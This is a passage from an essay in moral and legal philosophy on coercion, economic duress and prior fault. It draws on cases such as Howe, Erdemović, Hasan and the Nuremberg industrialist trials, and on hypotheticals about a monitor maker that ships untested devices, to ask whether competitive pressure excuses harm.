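A runner's coach could coerce her by threatening to drop her from the team unless she accepts an injection, because he has no right to drop her for refusing. If she gives in, most people would blame him more than her. But if she takes the drug because her rivals do, the runners who are still clean can make the same complaint about her that she makes about the others. Murray's point justifies drug testing by sports authorities better than it excuses an athlete who fails a test.

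If Vell had skipped tests that the law requires, Corran would have a real grievance. Corran could report Vell to the regulator or sue, but it would not be justified in skipping its own tests in reply, because the people it would put at risk had done nothing to Corran.

### Economic duress

Judges have to distinguish coercion from ordinary pressure, because people who sign contracts under pressure sometimes ask courts to release them. For much of the history of the common law, only threats of violence or imprisonment counted as duress. Courts now also recognise economic duress, which is improper financial pressure by the other party. *Economic duress as contextual disqualification* (Kiener and Patterson, 2026) describes a widely used test for it. The other party must have made a threat or taken some action, that threat or action must have been improper, and it must have left the victim no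 reasonable alternative.

Hard circumstances alone do not make an agreement coerced. In one American case, the owners of a painting had sold it under oppressive conditions to secure their safety. The court accepted this but let the sale stand because the defendant, the Metropolitan Museum of Art, had not caused the danger. Wertheimer argued in support of such rulings that we want to be able to give valid consent to surgery if we get cancer, even though we hope never to have it. Similarly, a company close to bankruptcy needs to be able to sign a binding loan agreement, because lenders would stay away if its desperation made the agreement invalid.

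The size of a threatened loss does not by itself show that someone was coerced. Kiener and Patterson borrow two cases from the philosopher Tom Dougherty, in which a man wants to get into the VIP area of a struggling club. He threatens to stay away in one case and to spread false rumours in the other. Either would cost the owner $1,000, and in both cases the owner lets him in. Dougherty thinks the owner's consent is valid only in the first case, because customers are free to stay away but not to lie. Kiener and Patterson agree, and add that business owners could not complain if a competitor put them out of business through greater skill.

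Lawful threats are harder to judge, since a blackmailer may threaten only to report a real crime. In *Al Nehayan v Kent* (2018), an English court held that such pressure is illegitimate when the demand has no reasonable grounds and reasonable, honest people would not think the threat a proper way to support it. The hospital's ultimatum to Corran would clearly be legitimate by this standard, because a hospital has good reason to want monitors before the winter and changing supplier is an ordinary way to get them. If the hospital knew that the tests were unfinished, its demand would be harder to defend. Kiener and Patterson object that words like "reasonable" and "proper" leave a great deal open, and judges still disagree about what makes a lawful threat illegitimate.

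Their own account, contextual disqualification, develops an idea from the early modern jurist Samuel Pufendorf. Someone who claims a right under a contract makes a demand on the other party, and they have the standing to do so only if they obtained that party's consent properly. Someone who extracts consent by wronging the other party therefore cannot rely on it. This shifts attention from how frightened the victim was to how the other side behaved.

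Kiener and Patterson consider a manufacturer that urgently needs a machine part to fulfil a government contract. Its regular supplier notices the urgency and demands five times the usual price. Suppose that paying would cost the manufacturer £400,000 and missing the contract would cost it £450,000. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg called the difference between the two costs (£50,000) the coercive pressure and their sum (£850,000) the coercive burden. The pressure is small, so the manufacturer could reasonably refuse, but Kiener and Patterson think the supplier coerces it anyway because both options are so bad. They conclude that courts should not require that the coerced party had no reasonable alternative.

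That conclusion may be right, but the example is doubtful because the manufacturer may not have had a right to the part on the old terms unless an earlier agreement fixed the price. The supplier in *Austin Instrument v Loral* (1971) behaved worse. It demanded higher prices and threatened to stop deliveries that it had already agreed to make and that its customer needed for a government contract. New York's Court of Appeals found duress.

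Even a successful plea of economic duress would do little for Corran's directors, because it releases the victim from a bargain with the party that applied the pressure. If a sensor supplier had threatened Corran as Austin threatened Loral, Corran could have escaped the supplier's prices. A user who took too much insulin on a cold morning was not part of that bargain, so she would still have a complaint against Corran.

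### Who answers for the harm

White's account of why coercion is wrong helps explain why we blame the coercer for what the victim does. A robber ought not to shoot the cashier, whether or not she hands over the money. By threatening her, he makes it her job to ensure that he doesn't. When she hands over the money, its owner has a complaint against the robber, because he should not have given her that job.

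*Coercion and Moral Responsibility* (1999), a doctoral dissertation, explains the transfer of responsibility differently. It argues that the victim carries out a plan the coercer made for her, so she does not act with the independence that blame requires. She must still have had a good enough reason to give up control, and the dissertation accepts only a threat to immediately and permanently destroy her ability to live as an autonomous being. This standard would rule out nearly all commercial threats.

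On either account, Corran cannot pass a hospitalised user's complaint about her injury on to Vell or anyone else. Vell did not make Corran responsible for Vell's good behaviour, and it had no plan for Corran to carry out. Corran's own directors chose the date and decided not to tell buyers about the unfinished tests.

The directors may still have a defence, because people can escape blame even when there is no coercer to blame instead. Nobody threatened the climber who broke into the cabin, but Dickson would have excused him because he was freezing to death. Directors who plead hard circumstances have to show how hard those circumstances were, and saying that Vell forced them does not help them do so.

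## When duress excuses

Duress is the plea that a person did wrong because of a threat or danger that nobody could fairly have expected them to resist. Philosophers largely agree that duress sometimes excuses, but they disagree about why. The reason matters for Corran's directors because it determines whether other kinds of pressure could also excuse them.

Two cases help test the explanations. Grace is a bank clerk. A robber puts a gun to her head, she opens the safe, and the bank loses £80,000. In the second case, a kidnapper has taken Marek's six-year-old daughter, Hana. The kidnapper phones Marek at noon and says he will crush her right hand unless, by six o'clock, Marek has crushed the hand of Ilyas, a joiner the kidnapper has a grudge against. Marek thinks about it all afternoon. He decides that the police would not find Hana in time, and at five he goes to Ilyas's workshop with a hammer.

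Grace probably did nothing wrong, so she hardly needs an excuse. Her life is worth more than £80,000, and the bank would presumably have told her to open the safe. Marek, however, did wrong. One hand would have been ruined whatever he chose, so he prevented no harm overall, and Ilyas had done nothing to deserve the injury. Yet most people would hesitate to blame Marek the way they would blame a man who did the same thing for money.

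### An overpowered will

One explanation is that a serious threat overpowers the person's will. The French penal code excuses anyone who acts under a force "which he could not resist", according to a survey of national laws by the ICTY (1997), the UN tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Belgian courts require that the threat annihilate the person's free will.

The Supreme Court of Canada reasoned similarly in *R v Ruzic* (2001), which Klineberg (2002) examined in a law thesis. In 1994, a gang member in Belgrade approached Marijana Ruzic repeatedly, burned her with a cigarette lighter and threatened to harm her mother. He then strapped heroin to her body and sent her to Toronto. The court held that the state must not punish people whose acts are "morally involuntary", a phrase it had used about the lost climber in *Perka*.

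This explanation fits neither Grace nor Marek. Grace has to remember the combination and dial it correctly, and Marek spends five hours weighing what to do. The Scottish judge Lord Kilbrandon, whom the ICTY quotes, thought that someone who yields to a threat makes "a calculated decision to do what he knows to be wrong". Extreme terror can excuse a person by stopping them from thinking or acting, but Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, class paralysing fear with severe agoraphobia, as damage to a person's capacity for self-control. Duress is different because it can excuse people whose capacities are intact.

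If the strength of the fear were what mattered, we would also have to excuse a clerk so timid that she handed over the money when someone raised his voice, and blame a calm clerk who handed it over with a gun at her head. Klineberg argues that people in Ruzic's position do choose, though with difficulty, and that the excuse rests on the value of what they choose. In her view, judges who talk about lost choice are making a moral judgment without admitting it.

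### A fair opportunity to do right

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought it crucial that the people we punish had normal capacities for obeying the law and "a fair opportunity to exercise these capacities". Brink and Nelkin extend this idea to moral blame. On their account, a responsible person can tell right from wrong and act on that knowledge, and her situation gives her a fair opportunity to do so. Duress removes that opportunity without impairing her abilities. They see the same unfairness in punishing someone under a law passed after the act, since that person also had no fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing.

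Brink and Nelkin count the act as justified if the threatened evil is worse than the wrongdoing, which is the right result for Grace. If the threatened evil is substantial but smaller, they consider the act wrong but excuse it when the pressure was more than a person could or should be expected to resist. They also think a hard choice posed by nature can excuse in much the same way as a threat, citing Aristotle's captain. Finkelstein, in *Duress*, likewise finds it arbitrary to separate legal defences according to where the danger came from. If they are right, Corran's directors can plead duress even though nobody coerced them.

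It is hard to say what makes an opportunity "fair". Marek could have refused, or called the police and hoped. If we say he had no fair opportunity to do right, we mean that we could not fairly ask him to let Hana lose her hand, and we still need to explain why. Brink and Nelkin accept that the line between justified and excused acts depends on whether morality lets people give extra weight to those close to them. If a father may count his daughter's hand for more than a stranger's, Marek might even have been justified. Ilyas would object, and his objection is a good reason to treat Marek as excused at most.

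### No ill will

P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that resentment is a reaction to the "good or ill will or indifference or lack of concern" that others show us. Gunnemyr and Touborg quote this remark and list R. Jay Wallace among the philosophers who developed the idea, which also underlies Silver and Garofalo's view that an excuse stops us from inferring ill will from a wrongful act. Wallace holds that people excused by a threat have not really broken a moral obligation. On his account, Marek would have wronged Ilyas no more than Grace wronged the bank. Brink and Nelkin object that Wallace fails to distinguish properly between justification and excuse.

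In *Culpability and Duress*, Gideon Rosen applies the idea to people who plainly did wrong, including a real soldier whom others forced at gunpoint to take part in a massacre of civilian prisoners. Rosen thinks the soldier acted freely and impermissibly, yet without showing "an insufficiently good will". He argues that even a thoroughly decent person, who cares enough about morality, will not always be moved to do what he knows he ought to do. By this reasoning, Marek may care about Ilyas as much as anyone should and still pick up the hammer.

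Rosen admits that this claim about decent people may be controversial, and Baron, in *Culpability, Excuse, and the ‘Ill Will’ Condition*, questions whether blame requires ill will at all. We also can't observe how much Marek cares, so we have to infer it from what he did and what he was trying to prevent. If the kidnapper had threatened only to cut off Hana's hair, and Marek had still crushed Ilyas's hand, we would conclude that he cared too little about Ilyas. We would also think worse of him if he had left without calling an ambulance.

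### What a decent person might do

Finkelstein thinks that someone acting under duress can accept responsibility, admit that the act was bad and still argue that it was understandable. On this view, Austin left something out when he wrote that people who offer an excuse do not accept full responsibility for what they did. Finkelstein argues that duress excuses because the act comes from a trait we endorse, such as Grace's prudence or Marek's loyalty. A man who maims a stranger for £50,000 may feel just as strong a pull, but it comes from greed, which we do not endorse.

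To decide whether an act is "understandable" in the sense that excuses, we have to ask whether someone with the same good trait and proper concern for strangers might have done it. Seeing why the person did it is not enough, because we can also see why Galahad sticks pins in the flag. A good trait is not enough either, since gang members can be loyal, and so is a Corran director who ships an untested monitor for the sake of four hundred colleagues. With this test added, Finkelstein's account comes close to Rosen's, and both give a reason why we could not fairly ask Marek to refuse. The three accounts fit together better than any of them fits the idea of an overpowered will.

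### Marek still has to answer for it

Unlike a kidnapper who grabs Marek's arm and swings the hammer with it, one who threatens him needs Marek to think the threat over and decide. Bagnoli (2018), in *Claiming Responsibility for Action Under Duress*, argues that because coercion by threat works only through the victim's own deliberation, it does not cancel the victim's responsibility. She adds that this does not make the coercer's wrong less serious, because he has wronged the victim in the exercise of her power to deliberate. The doctoral dissertation that compared coercion to carrying out someone else's plan reached a different conclusion, at least for the gravest threats.

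Bagnoli's view fits how we would expect Marek to behave. He should visit Ilyas in hospital, apologise and offer to pay for his lost work. If he said that the injury had nothing to do with him because the kidnapper caused it, we would think less of him, even if we did not blame him for using the hammer. So a successful plea of duress, like the captain's justified act, can leave a moral remainder.

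### Reasonable firmness

Courts need more definite conditions. The best-known are in section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962. It allows the defence to someone who acted because of force, or a threat of force, that "a person of reasonable firmness" in the same situation would have been unable to resist. It denies the defence to people who recklessly exposed themselves to the threat. Because the standard is ordinary firmness, Grace does not have to be unusually brave to qualify, but a timid clerk who gives in to a raised voice has no defence.

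According to Finkelstein, American courts generally require for a duress defence that the defendant faced an illegal threat of imminent death or serious injury and had no reasonable chance to escape. Loss of reputation does not usually count. One doctor who claimed that she had written false prescriptions under duress lost the defence because she had passed up a reasonable opportunity to get away.

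Finkelstein thinks judges require an imminent threat because a danger close at hand is more likely to have been the real reason for the act and leaves less time to find another way out. Ruzic's case shows how this reasoning can go wrong. Canada's statutory defence required a threat of immediate harm from somebody present at the crime, but Ruzic carried heroin through a Toronto airport because of a threat to her mother in Belgrade. Klineberg reports that people there had little confidence that the authorities would protect them, so Ruzic may have had no safe way out even though the danger was weeks old.

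Countries differ about which losses count. The German code excuses a wrongful act that averts an imminent danger to the life, limb or liberty of the person or of someone close to them, so Marek could plead it. The excuse fails if one could fairly expect the person to bear the risk. The ICTY's survey shows that the codes of Norway, Sweden and Japan also cover threats to property, which would be more promising for a company. But they weigh the harm avoided against the harm caused, and in Japan the harm caused must not exceed the harm avoided.

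This is the condition of proportion, which can be read in two ways. Cassese (1997), in *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese*, lists it among the requirements that courts have set in war crimes cases, and takes it to mean that the crime must be the lesser of two evils. This would exclude Marek, since he caused exactly as much harm as he prevented. But an act that is the lesser evil is usually justified and needs no excuse, so a looser reading makes more sense for an excuse. The harm a person causes may equal or even exceed the harm avoided, provided it is not so much greater that a decent person would have refused. Marek may pass this test, but he would not if he had killed Ilyas to save Hana's hand.

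### Killing an innocent person

English judges do not weigh the harms when the defendant has committed murder. In the leading case, a 35-year-old man called Murray ordered two killings. According to *R v Howe & Bannister*, a summary of the case, Howe, 19, and Bannister, 20, first kicked and punched a 17-year-old, whom another youth then strangled. The following night Howe and Bannister strangled a 19-year-old themselves. They said Murray had threatened them with the same treatment as the first victim. The House of Lords ruled in *Regina Respondent and Howe Appellant* (1987) that duress is not a defence to murder, whether or not the defendant struck the fatal blow.

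Lord Griffiths based the rule on the special sanctity of human life. Lord Mackay thought it repugnant for the law to recognise anyone's right to choose that one innocent person should die in place of another. This is a strong argument against treating such a killing as justified, but an excuse does not give anybody a right to kill. We could excuse a terrified 19-year-old while insisting that he had no right to choose who should die. *Killing Under Duress* (1989) makes the related criticism that the judges' view of duress was too simple, because duress can justify some acts and merely excuse others.

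Ten years later the ICTY faced the same question about a massacre. Dražen Erdemović belonged to a Bosnian Serb army unit that shot captives after the fall of Srebrenica in July 1995. About 1,200 men and boys died in the killings in his case. He pleaded guilty but said his commander would have killed him if he had refused. IWPR, which covered the tribunal, reported that the appeals judges split three to two. The majority held that duress cannot be a complete defence for a soldier who has killed innocent people.

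Two of the majority, Gabrielle Kirk McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah, gave several reasons. They feared that the defence would encourage the crimes it excused, and quoted an English judge's worry that a gang leader could win immunity for his followers by terrorising them. They refused to compare the value of lives. They also thought soldiers should show more fortitude than civilians, since the risk of violent death comes with the job. But they accepted as a general principle that a person who acts under threat of death is less blameworthy.

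The best-known objection, from the commentary to the Model Penal Code, is that a law is hypocritical if it holds people to a standard that their judges could not affirm they would meet themselves. McDonald and Vohrah replied that their rule does not demand heroism, because a court can reduce the sentence, even to nothing. This answers the complaint about punishment, but a conviction also condemns people, and on Rosen's argument, some of them may not deserve blame. A reduced sentence was also not possible for Howe, because English law then imposed a mandatory life sentence for murder.

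In his dissent, Antonio Cassese argued that if international law has no special rule about killing, its general rule on duress applies. He agreed that people who kill to save themselves will usually fail the condition of proportion. But he made an exception for cases where others would certainly have killed the victims anyway, because a soldier who refuses in that case dies too and saves nobody. McDonald and Vohrah rejected the exception as strict utilitarian logic. They also thought it odd that the exception would not excuse a father who shoots strangers to save his child. Their criticism seems fair, but it is also an argument for a wider defence.

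Much of the disagreement is about what rule courts should announce, and a wise rule can condemn some people who are not to blame. So moral judgment need not follow the rule in every case. But the defendants in these cases lost even though they said they had feared death or torture.

### The conditions for a plea of competition

Excuses based on competition are usually about money. They therefore fail the American legal test for duress, which requires a threat of violence, but a moral excuse need not depend on such a threat. The explanations of duress suggest three conditions that an excuse based on competition would have to meet.

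- **The loss must be grave.** Only something very serious could lead a person with proper concern for others to do them wrong.
- **There must be no reasonable way out.** Someone with a tolerable alternative had a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing.
- **The harm imposed must be in proportion to the loss avoided.** A large gap between them suggests that the person cared too little about the victims.

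Competition can occasionally meet all three. Suppose that Tadeo owns a single lorry and bigger firms have cut their rates. If he pays his mechanic on Friday, as he promised, he will miss an instalment, and the lender will take the lorry and then his flat. The bank and his brother have both refused to give him money. So he pays the mechanic a month late. He has wronged the mechanic, but few people would blame him much, and if he explains and adds something for the delay, they may not blame him at all.

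Now suppose Tadeo can keep the lorry only by driving for twenty hours without sleep. The loss he fears is the same and he has no better way of avoiding it, but he would be putting other people's lives at risk. If he falls asleep and kills a cyclist, the threat of losing his flat may lessen our blame, but it will not excuse him.

The figures for Corran are less favourable. Suppose Vell's monitor is as safe as the ones people already own, so the launch cannot be the lesser evil. If Corran ships its monitor untested, it sells 30,000 this winter at £100 each, and 30 users go to hospital, one of whom dies. If it waits six weeks and corrects the fault, it sells 20,000, so its market share falls from half to a third and its revenue is £1 million lower.

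A loss of market share on this scale is unpleasant, but the company survives and nobody loses a home. Most of the money goes to Vell, whereas Philon's oil was lost at sea. The directors could also have told buyers about the unfinished tests or supplied clinics first, and, unlike Grace, they had time to think of something else. Even without those alternatives, they would have traded a stranger's life and 29 other people's hospital stays for £1 million in sales.

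The directors might reply that each buyer ran only a 1 in 30,000 risk of dying, and that every business puts people at some risk. Delivery vans kill pedestrians, and we don't ask firms to stop delivering. Proportion does matter, and a company need not give up £1 million to remove a one-in-a-billion danger. But we accept delivery vans partly because their owners test the brakes. Corran's directors skipped the equivalent test, so they did not know how large the risk was when they imposed it. They also did not tell the people who would bear it.

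Unlike Howe, the directors never meant to kill anyone, so the English rule that duress does not excuse murder does not settle their case. A man forced at gunpoint to drive a getaway car through red lights may have an excuse, even though he endangers pedestrians. But he is trying to save his own life, whereas the directors were trying to avoid losing market share.

Suppose instead that waiting would have closed Corran. Its four hundred staff would have lost their jobs, and some might have lost their homes. That loss would be grave, but proportion would still be a serious obstacle to excusing the directors. If a technician passed a monitor she knew was faulty to save her own job, most people would understand her fear but would still blame her if the user died. It is hard to see how four hundred such fears could fully excuse the directors, though they are a strong reason to blame the directors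 less.

The directors' occupation also weakens their claim of duress. Cassese noted that in some countries a special duty towards the victim can rule out duress, and the German code can require people with a special legal relationship to a danger to bear it. McDonald and Vohrah expected soldiers to face death because it is a hazard of their work. Losing customers is likewise a hazard of running a company, and people with diabetes rely on the makers of their monitors to finish testing even when a rival is about to launch.

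## Willing agents and pressure of one's own making

Suppose waiting really would have ruined Corran and its directors had no reasonable way out. Their excuse could still fail if they had meant to skip the tests anyway or had brought the pressure on themselves.

### Three versions of Jones

Harry Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, imagined a man, Jones, who decides for his own reasons to do something. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it, and Jones does it. Frankfurt argued that Jones's responsibility depends on what part the threat played in his action.

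Jones might be so stubborn that he always does what he has decided, whatever the consequences. The threat then has no effect on him and does not reduce his responsibility. Or he might be so terrified that he forgets his earlier decision and thinks only of the penalty. Frankfurt would hold this Jones responsible for the decision but not for the act. Or Jones might be a reasonable man who takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but who acts for his original reasons. Frankfurt thinks he is exactly as responsible as he would have been if nobody had threatened him.

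One objection is that the reasonable Jones could have defied the threat and taken the penalty, so he did have an alternative. Frankfurt answered with another case, in which a man called Black wants Jones to do something and watches him make up his mind. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will make him do it, using whatever method the objector agrees would leave Jones no alternative. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black never steps in. Frankfurt concluded that Jones had no alternative and is still fully responsible. Philosophers still argue about this case, but even someone who rejects it can agree that a threat does not excuse an act if it played no part in bringing the act about.

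Suppose Corran's directors voted on 1 October to drop the last six weeks of testing to save £300,000 in laboratory fees. On 20 October they learned about Vell and realised that waiting would now ruin them. They later tell the journalist, truthfully, that waiting would have ruined them. Frankfurt would call this excuse disingenuous, because they know that the threat of ruin was not why they dropped the tests.

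Knowing that the directors would have shipped without the pressure does not settle such cases, because the terrified Jones would also have acted without the threat, and Frankfurt excuses him. What people would have done is good evidence of their motive, but they may have acted on a different one when the time came.

People often act from mixed motives. Frankfurt proposed that a person is not responsible for an act if he did it "only because" he could not have done otherwise. This test excuses Grace, the bank clerk, if she opened the safe only because of the gun, even if she dislikes the bank and enjoys seeing it lose £80,000. It would not excuse directors who shipped partly from fear of ruin and partly for a bonus. That seems too strict if the bonus was small and the fear would have been enough by itself. It may be better to say that the bonus weakens their excuse without removing it.

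Motive matters less to a justification. If shipping keeps 60 people out of hospital, it does so whatever the directors' motives. We might think badly of directors who did the right thing to save on laboratory fees, but we could not say that they should have waited.

According to the teaching handout *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), Frankfurt argues in *Coercion and Moral Responsibility* (1973) that a man who hands over his wallet because that seems wiser than taking a beating has made a choice and remains responsible for it. Frankfurt counts a threat as coercive only if it works through a motive that the victim cannot control and would prefer not to be moved by. His example is a man so terrified of bees that he will do what he is told to avoid a sting, even if he thinks the sting would be the more reasonable choice. An offer can coerce in the same way, as when a man who dislikes his own longing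 for fame cannot turn down a chance at it.

Like Brink and Nelkin, Frankfurt thinks the source of the danger is irrelevant, so a natural avalanche can limit a person's freedom as much as one that an enemy threatens to start. But how Corran's directors regard their own motives matters a great deal. A director who is proud of his will to win is not coerced by it, however strong it is.

Frankfurt's later test is less convincing as a test of blame. Marek, who crushed a stranger's hand to save his daughter's, would not wish away the love that moved him. By this test he was not coerced, yet most people would hesitate to blame him. Asking what actually moved the person, as the 1969 paper does, is more useful for judging an excuse.

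### The industrialists at Nuremberg

Judges had to answer that question after the Second World War, when American military tribunals at Nuremberg tried German industrialists for using forced labour. These crimes were incomparably worse than an early product launch. The trials are relevant here only for the legal test the judges used to decide whether pressure excused defendants who pleaded it.

Friedrich Flick and five colleagues ran a large coal and steel group that used workers from the government's forced labour programme. According to *The Flick Trial*, a published report of the case, they knew that objecting was futile and dangerous. The authorities treated anything that slowed war production as sabotage, and sometimes punished it with death. The prosecution argued that the defendants had not faced a "clear and present danger". The tribunal disagreed because the secret police were always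 ready to act. It accepted the defence of necessity for four of the six defendants.

The tribunal refused the full defence to Flick and to Bernhard Weiss. With Flick's approval, Weiss had sought a larger quota of railway freight cars than the government required, and had helped to obtain a large number of Russian prisoners of war to build them. The judges observed that the plant's managers had started this themselves to keep the plant close to full capacity, not out of fear. All six men lived under the same secret police, but nobody had pressed Flick and Weiss to do these things.

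A company can apply this test to itself by asking whether it did more than the pressure required. If Corran had to ship by Friday to survive, that might explain the missing tests, but it would not explain why the company also doubled production or removed a warning about cold rooms from the manual.

Flick also belonged to a circle of businessmen who gave money each year to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. He suggested that he had seen membership as a kind of insurance. The tribunal had no evidence of compulsion like that behind the labour programme, and some members had left the circle and survived. Those who left were less prominent than Flick, so their survival does not prove that he could have left safely. Still, what happened to people who refused is some of the best evidence of how strong the pressure was. If another maker of monitors had delayed a launch in an earlier winter and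 stayed in business, Corran's talk of ruin would be harder to believe.

In *United States v Krupp* (1948), another tribunal tried Alfried Krupp and eleven officials of his family's arms firm. The defendants said they could meet the government's production quotas only with forced labour. The judges were willing to assume that the regime was as oppressive as the defendants claimed. But they held that compulsion must "actually operate upon the will of the accused", so that he does what he would not otherwise have done. He cannot plead necessity if his will "coincides" with that of the people threatening him. The judges found that the firm had an "ardent desire" for forced labour, and convicted eleven of the twelve on the forced-labour charge. In effect, they treated the defendants like the reasonable Jones.

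The Nuernberg Military Tribunal judges in the Krupp case also thought that the worst likely penalty for refusing was that Krupp would lose his plant and the others their posts. Even in a concentration camp, they added, the defendants would have been no worse off than the thousands of victims they exposed to danger every day. The judges also saw a contradiction in the defendants' claims that they had obeyed for fear of the Gestapo, the secret police, and that they had defied it to help the workers, for example by backing a company doctor who did not want to carry out an order to interfere with the pregnancies of women from the east. Someone may be able to defy a small order and not a large one, but a person who claims credit for resisting has to explain why resistance was impossible on the occasion in question.

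It is risky to attribute one will to a whole group. Ewald Loeser, one of the eleven, had resigned from Krupp during the war after a disagreement over its policies, and the presiding judge was convinced that he had belonged to the underground opposition to Hitler. The judge still felt bound to find him guilty, but thought the time he had already spent in prison was punishment enough. The tribunal insisted that guilt is personal. Likewise, a director who argued for finishing the tests and gave in on the last evening has a better excuse than the colleagues who had wanted to skip them since October.

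The Nuernberg Military Tribunal that tried the directors of the chemical company I.G. Farben drew a general rule from earlier judgments, including the one in Flick's case. People cannot plead necessity if they were responsible for the order they obeyed, went beyond what it required, or acted on their own initiative. In a dissent that the Mazal Library reproduces, one judge complained that his colleagues had applied the rule too leniently. Farben had largely set its own production quotas, because its planners had geared its output to the needs of the war. The judge therefore could not accept that its directors had no moral choice about how to meet those quotas. He added that it was no defence that they "would have preferred not to commit a crime".

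### Bad company

The rule about being responsible for an order concerns people who help to create the pressure they later use as an excuse. English judges face this issue when a criminal says that other criminals threatened him.

Aytach Hasan worked as a driver and minder for a woman who ran an escort agency. By his account, her boyfriend, Frank Sullivan, had a reputation as a violent drug dealer. In January 2000 Hasan forced his way into a house with a knife and tried to steal the contents of a safe. He said that Sullivan had threatened to harm him and his family, and had sent a man with a gun to make sure he carried out the theft.

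In the House of Lords' *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005), Lord Bingham quotes the four questions the trial judge gave the jury. Had threats driven Hasan to act as he did? Would they have driven a reasonable person of his age and background to do the same? Could he have avoided it without harm to his family? Had he voluntarily put himself in a position where he knew that threats were likely? The first question is close to Frankfurt's, and the last concerns what Hasan had done earlier.

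The jury convicted Hasan. According to e-lawresources' *R v Hasan*, the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, partly because the judge had not asked whether Hasan foresaw that someone would press him to commit this type of crime, but the House of Lords restored it. LCCSA's *R v Hasan* (2005), a summary from a London solicitors' association, explains the resulting rule that a person who chooses to associate with criminals loses the defence of duress if he foresaw, or ought reasonably to have foreseen, the risk that someone would compel him by threats of violence. e-lawresources' *The Defence of Duress in Criminal Law* describes similar rulings against people who ran up debts to drug dealers and then committed crimes under threat. These debtors are the closest parallel to a company that takes money on dangerous terms.

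The American *Model Penal Code* is more lenient than English law. Section 2.09(2) denies the defence of duress to people who recklessly exposed themselves to a threat, meaning that they knew duress was probable and ignored the risk. Those who ought to have known lose the defence only for crimes that a person can commit by negligence. Suppose a naive 18-year-old goes to work for a gang whose violence is obvious to everyone but her. If the gang forces her to commit a burglary, she could plead duress under the Code, but probably not in England.

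The Code is also more lenient towards people who recklessly cause an emergency and then choose the lesser evil. Suppose a camper ignores a fire ban, and the only way to stop her fire from reaching a village is to burn a neighbour's field. The village is worth saving however the fire began, so she ought to burn the field, and we can still blame her for lighting the fire. Similarly, if Corran's own promises had created its predicament, but shipping would keep 60 people out of hospital, the directors should ship and accept blame for the promises. Prior fault, which is blame for an earlier choice that put the agent in the predicament, weakens an excuse much more than it weakens a justification.

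### How far back blame goes

Philosophers speak of "tracing" when they explain a person's responsibility for an act by pointing to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we blame him for the crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving home.

Aristotle reasons this way in *Nicomachean Ethics* III.5, where he compares a thrown stone with a man who falls ill through loose living and ignoring his doctors. The man cannot now recover just by wishing to, but it was once up to him not to be ill. Aristotle also mentions laws that double the penalty for offences committed when drunk, since the offender could have avoided getting drunk.

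Manuel Vargas objected in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that people often could not have foreseen where an early choice would lead. He imagined Jeff, who decides as a teenager to become more of a jerk because the jerks at his school are popular. Years later, as a manager, Jeff is appallingly rude to employees he is laying off, and by then the rudeness comes naturally to him. As a teenager, he could hardly have foreseen this. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that Jeff only needed to be able to foresee that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly.

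The House of Lords took a similar view in *Hasan* when it held that a defendant need not have foreseen the type of crime. But if foreseeing harm in very general terms were enough, almost anyone would be responsible for almost anything, since we all know that our choices might lead to some harm. Baroness Hale, one of the judges, worried about a woman who stays with a violent husband and can foresee his violence, but may have no reason to expect him to force her to commit crimes. A sensible requirement is that the person could have foreseen the danger in enough detail to have a reason to choose differently at the time.

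### The founder who cannot slow down

Suppose that Sabine starts a company that makes driverless delivery vans. She goes through three steps:

1. In the first year she enters the market with £2 million from her savings and her friends.
2. In the third year she raises £40 million by promising investors the largest fleet in the country within two years. They may replace her if she misses the date. She turns down a lender who offers £15 million with no deadline, which would have paid for a smaller fleet.
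3. In the fifth year her engineers find that the vans brake late in heavy rain, and ask for four months to fix them. Sabine says that slowing down is impossible, because a rival would overtake her and the investors would appoint someone less careful. The vans stay on the road, and one of them hits a cyclist.

By the fifth year the pressure on Sabine is real, but much of it comes from the promise she made in the third. She could not have predicted the fault in the brakes, but anyone who promises a date for a machine that does not yet exist can foresee that a safety problem may turn up before then. That gave her a reason to take the smaller sum, or to ask for a term that extended the deadline during safety repairs. She also had two years to warn the investors that the date was at risk.

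Sabine's decision to enter the market does not count against her in the same way. Everyone who starts a business knows that rivals may turn up. If entry were enough to defeat an excuse, Tadeo could not use bigger firms' rate cuts as his, because he chose to buy a lorry. In her first year Sabine had not committed herself to any particular speed, and she could have left at a cost of £2 million.

It is less clear what we should blame her for. Suppose another founder, Piers, accepts the same terms, but his vans happen to brake well and nobody is hurt. If we blame Sabine only for the deal, she is no more to blame than Piers. If the deal cancels her excuse, she is also to blame for keeping the vans on the road, and so for the cyclist's injuries. English law takes the harsher view, which seems right in Sabine's case because she could at least have kept the vans in the depot during the several weeks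 of rain.

The harsher view is less plausible when the later pressure is extreme. Suppose Marek had once borrowed money from the man who kidnapped his daughter, knowing the man was violent. We would blame Marek for the loan, and perhaps blame him somewhat more for crushing Ilyas's hand than if he had never borrowed the money. But we would hardly treat him like someone who crushed it for money.

Some pressures are so predictable that the rules were written with them in mind. Krupp's lawyers argued that the emergency in the German war economy justified taking property in occupied countries. In extracts in the Red Cross casebook entry *United States v. Alfried Krupp et al*, the judges reply that the laws of war were designed for exactly such emergencies, and that letting a country ignore them whenever it thought its situation critical would abolish them. Rules on testing brakes likewise exist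 partly because manufacturers are in a hurry, so Sabine can't cite her hurry as a reason to ignore them.

### The rescuer

Foresight alone does not make it wrong to enter a dangerous situation. Suppose a doctor climbs a mountain in a storm to reach an injured walker, and another man climbs it the same night to win a bet. Both know they may be trapped, and each ends up breaking into a cabin to avoid freezing to death. The bettor was foolish to be there, and it would be fair to expect him to pay for the door without being asked. The doctor saw the danger just as clearly, but she was right to go, so she has no prior fault.

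English law may not always make an exception for her. In a 2008 case reported in the New Law Journal (2008), Lord Justice Dyson said the core question was whether the defendant had voluntarily entered a position where threats of violence were foreseeable. Read literally, this would count against a youth worker whom a gang threatens after he spends his evenings with its members to persuade them to leave. Judges would probably want to distinguish him from Hasan, and to do so they would have to ask why he was spending time with the gang.

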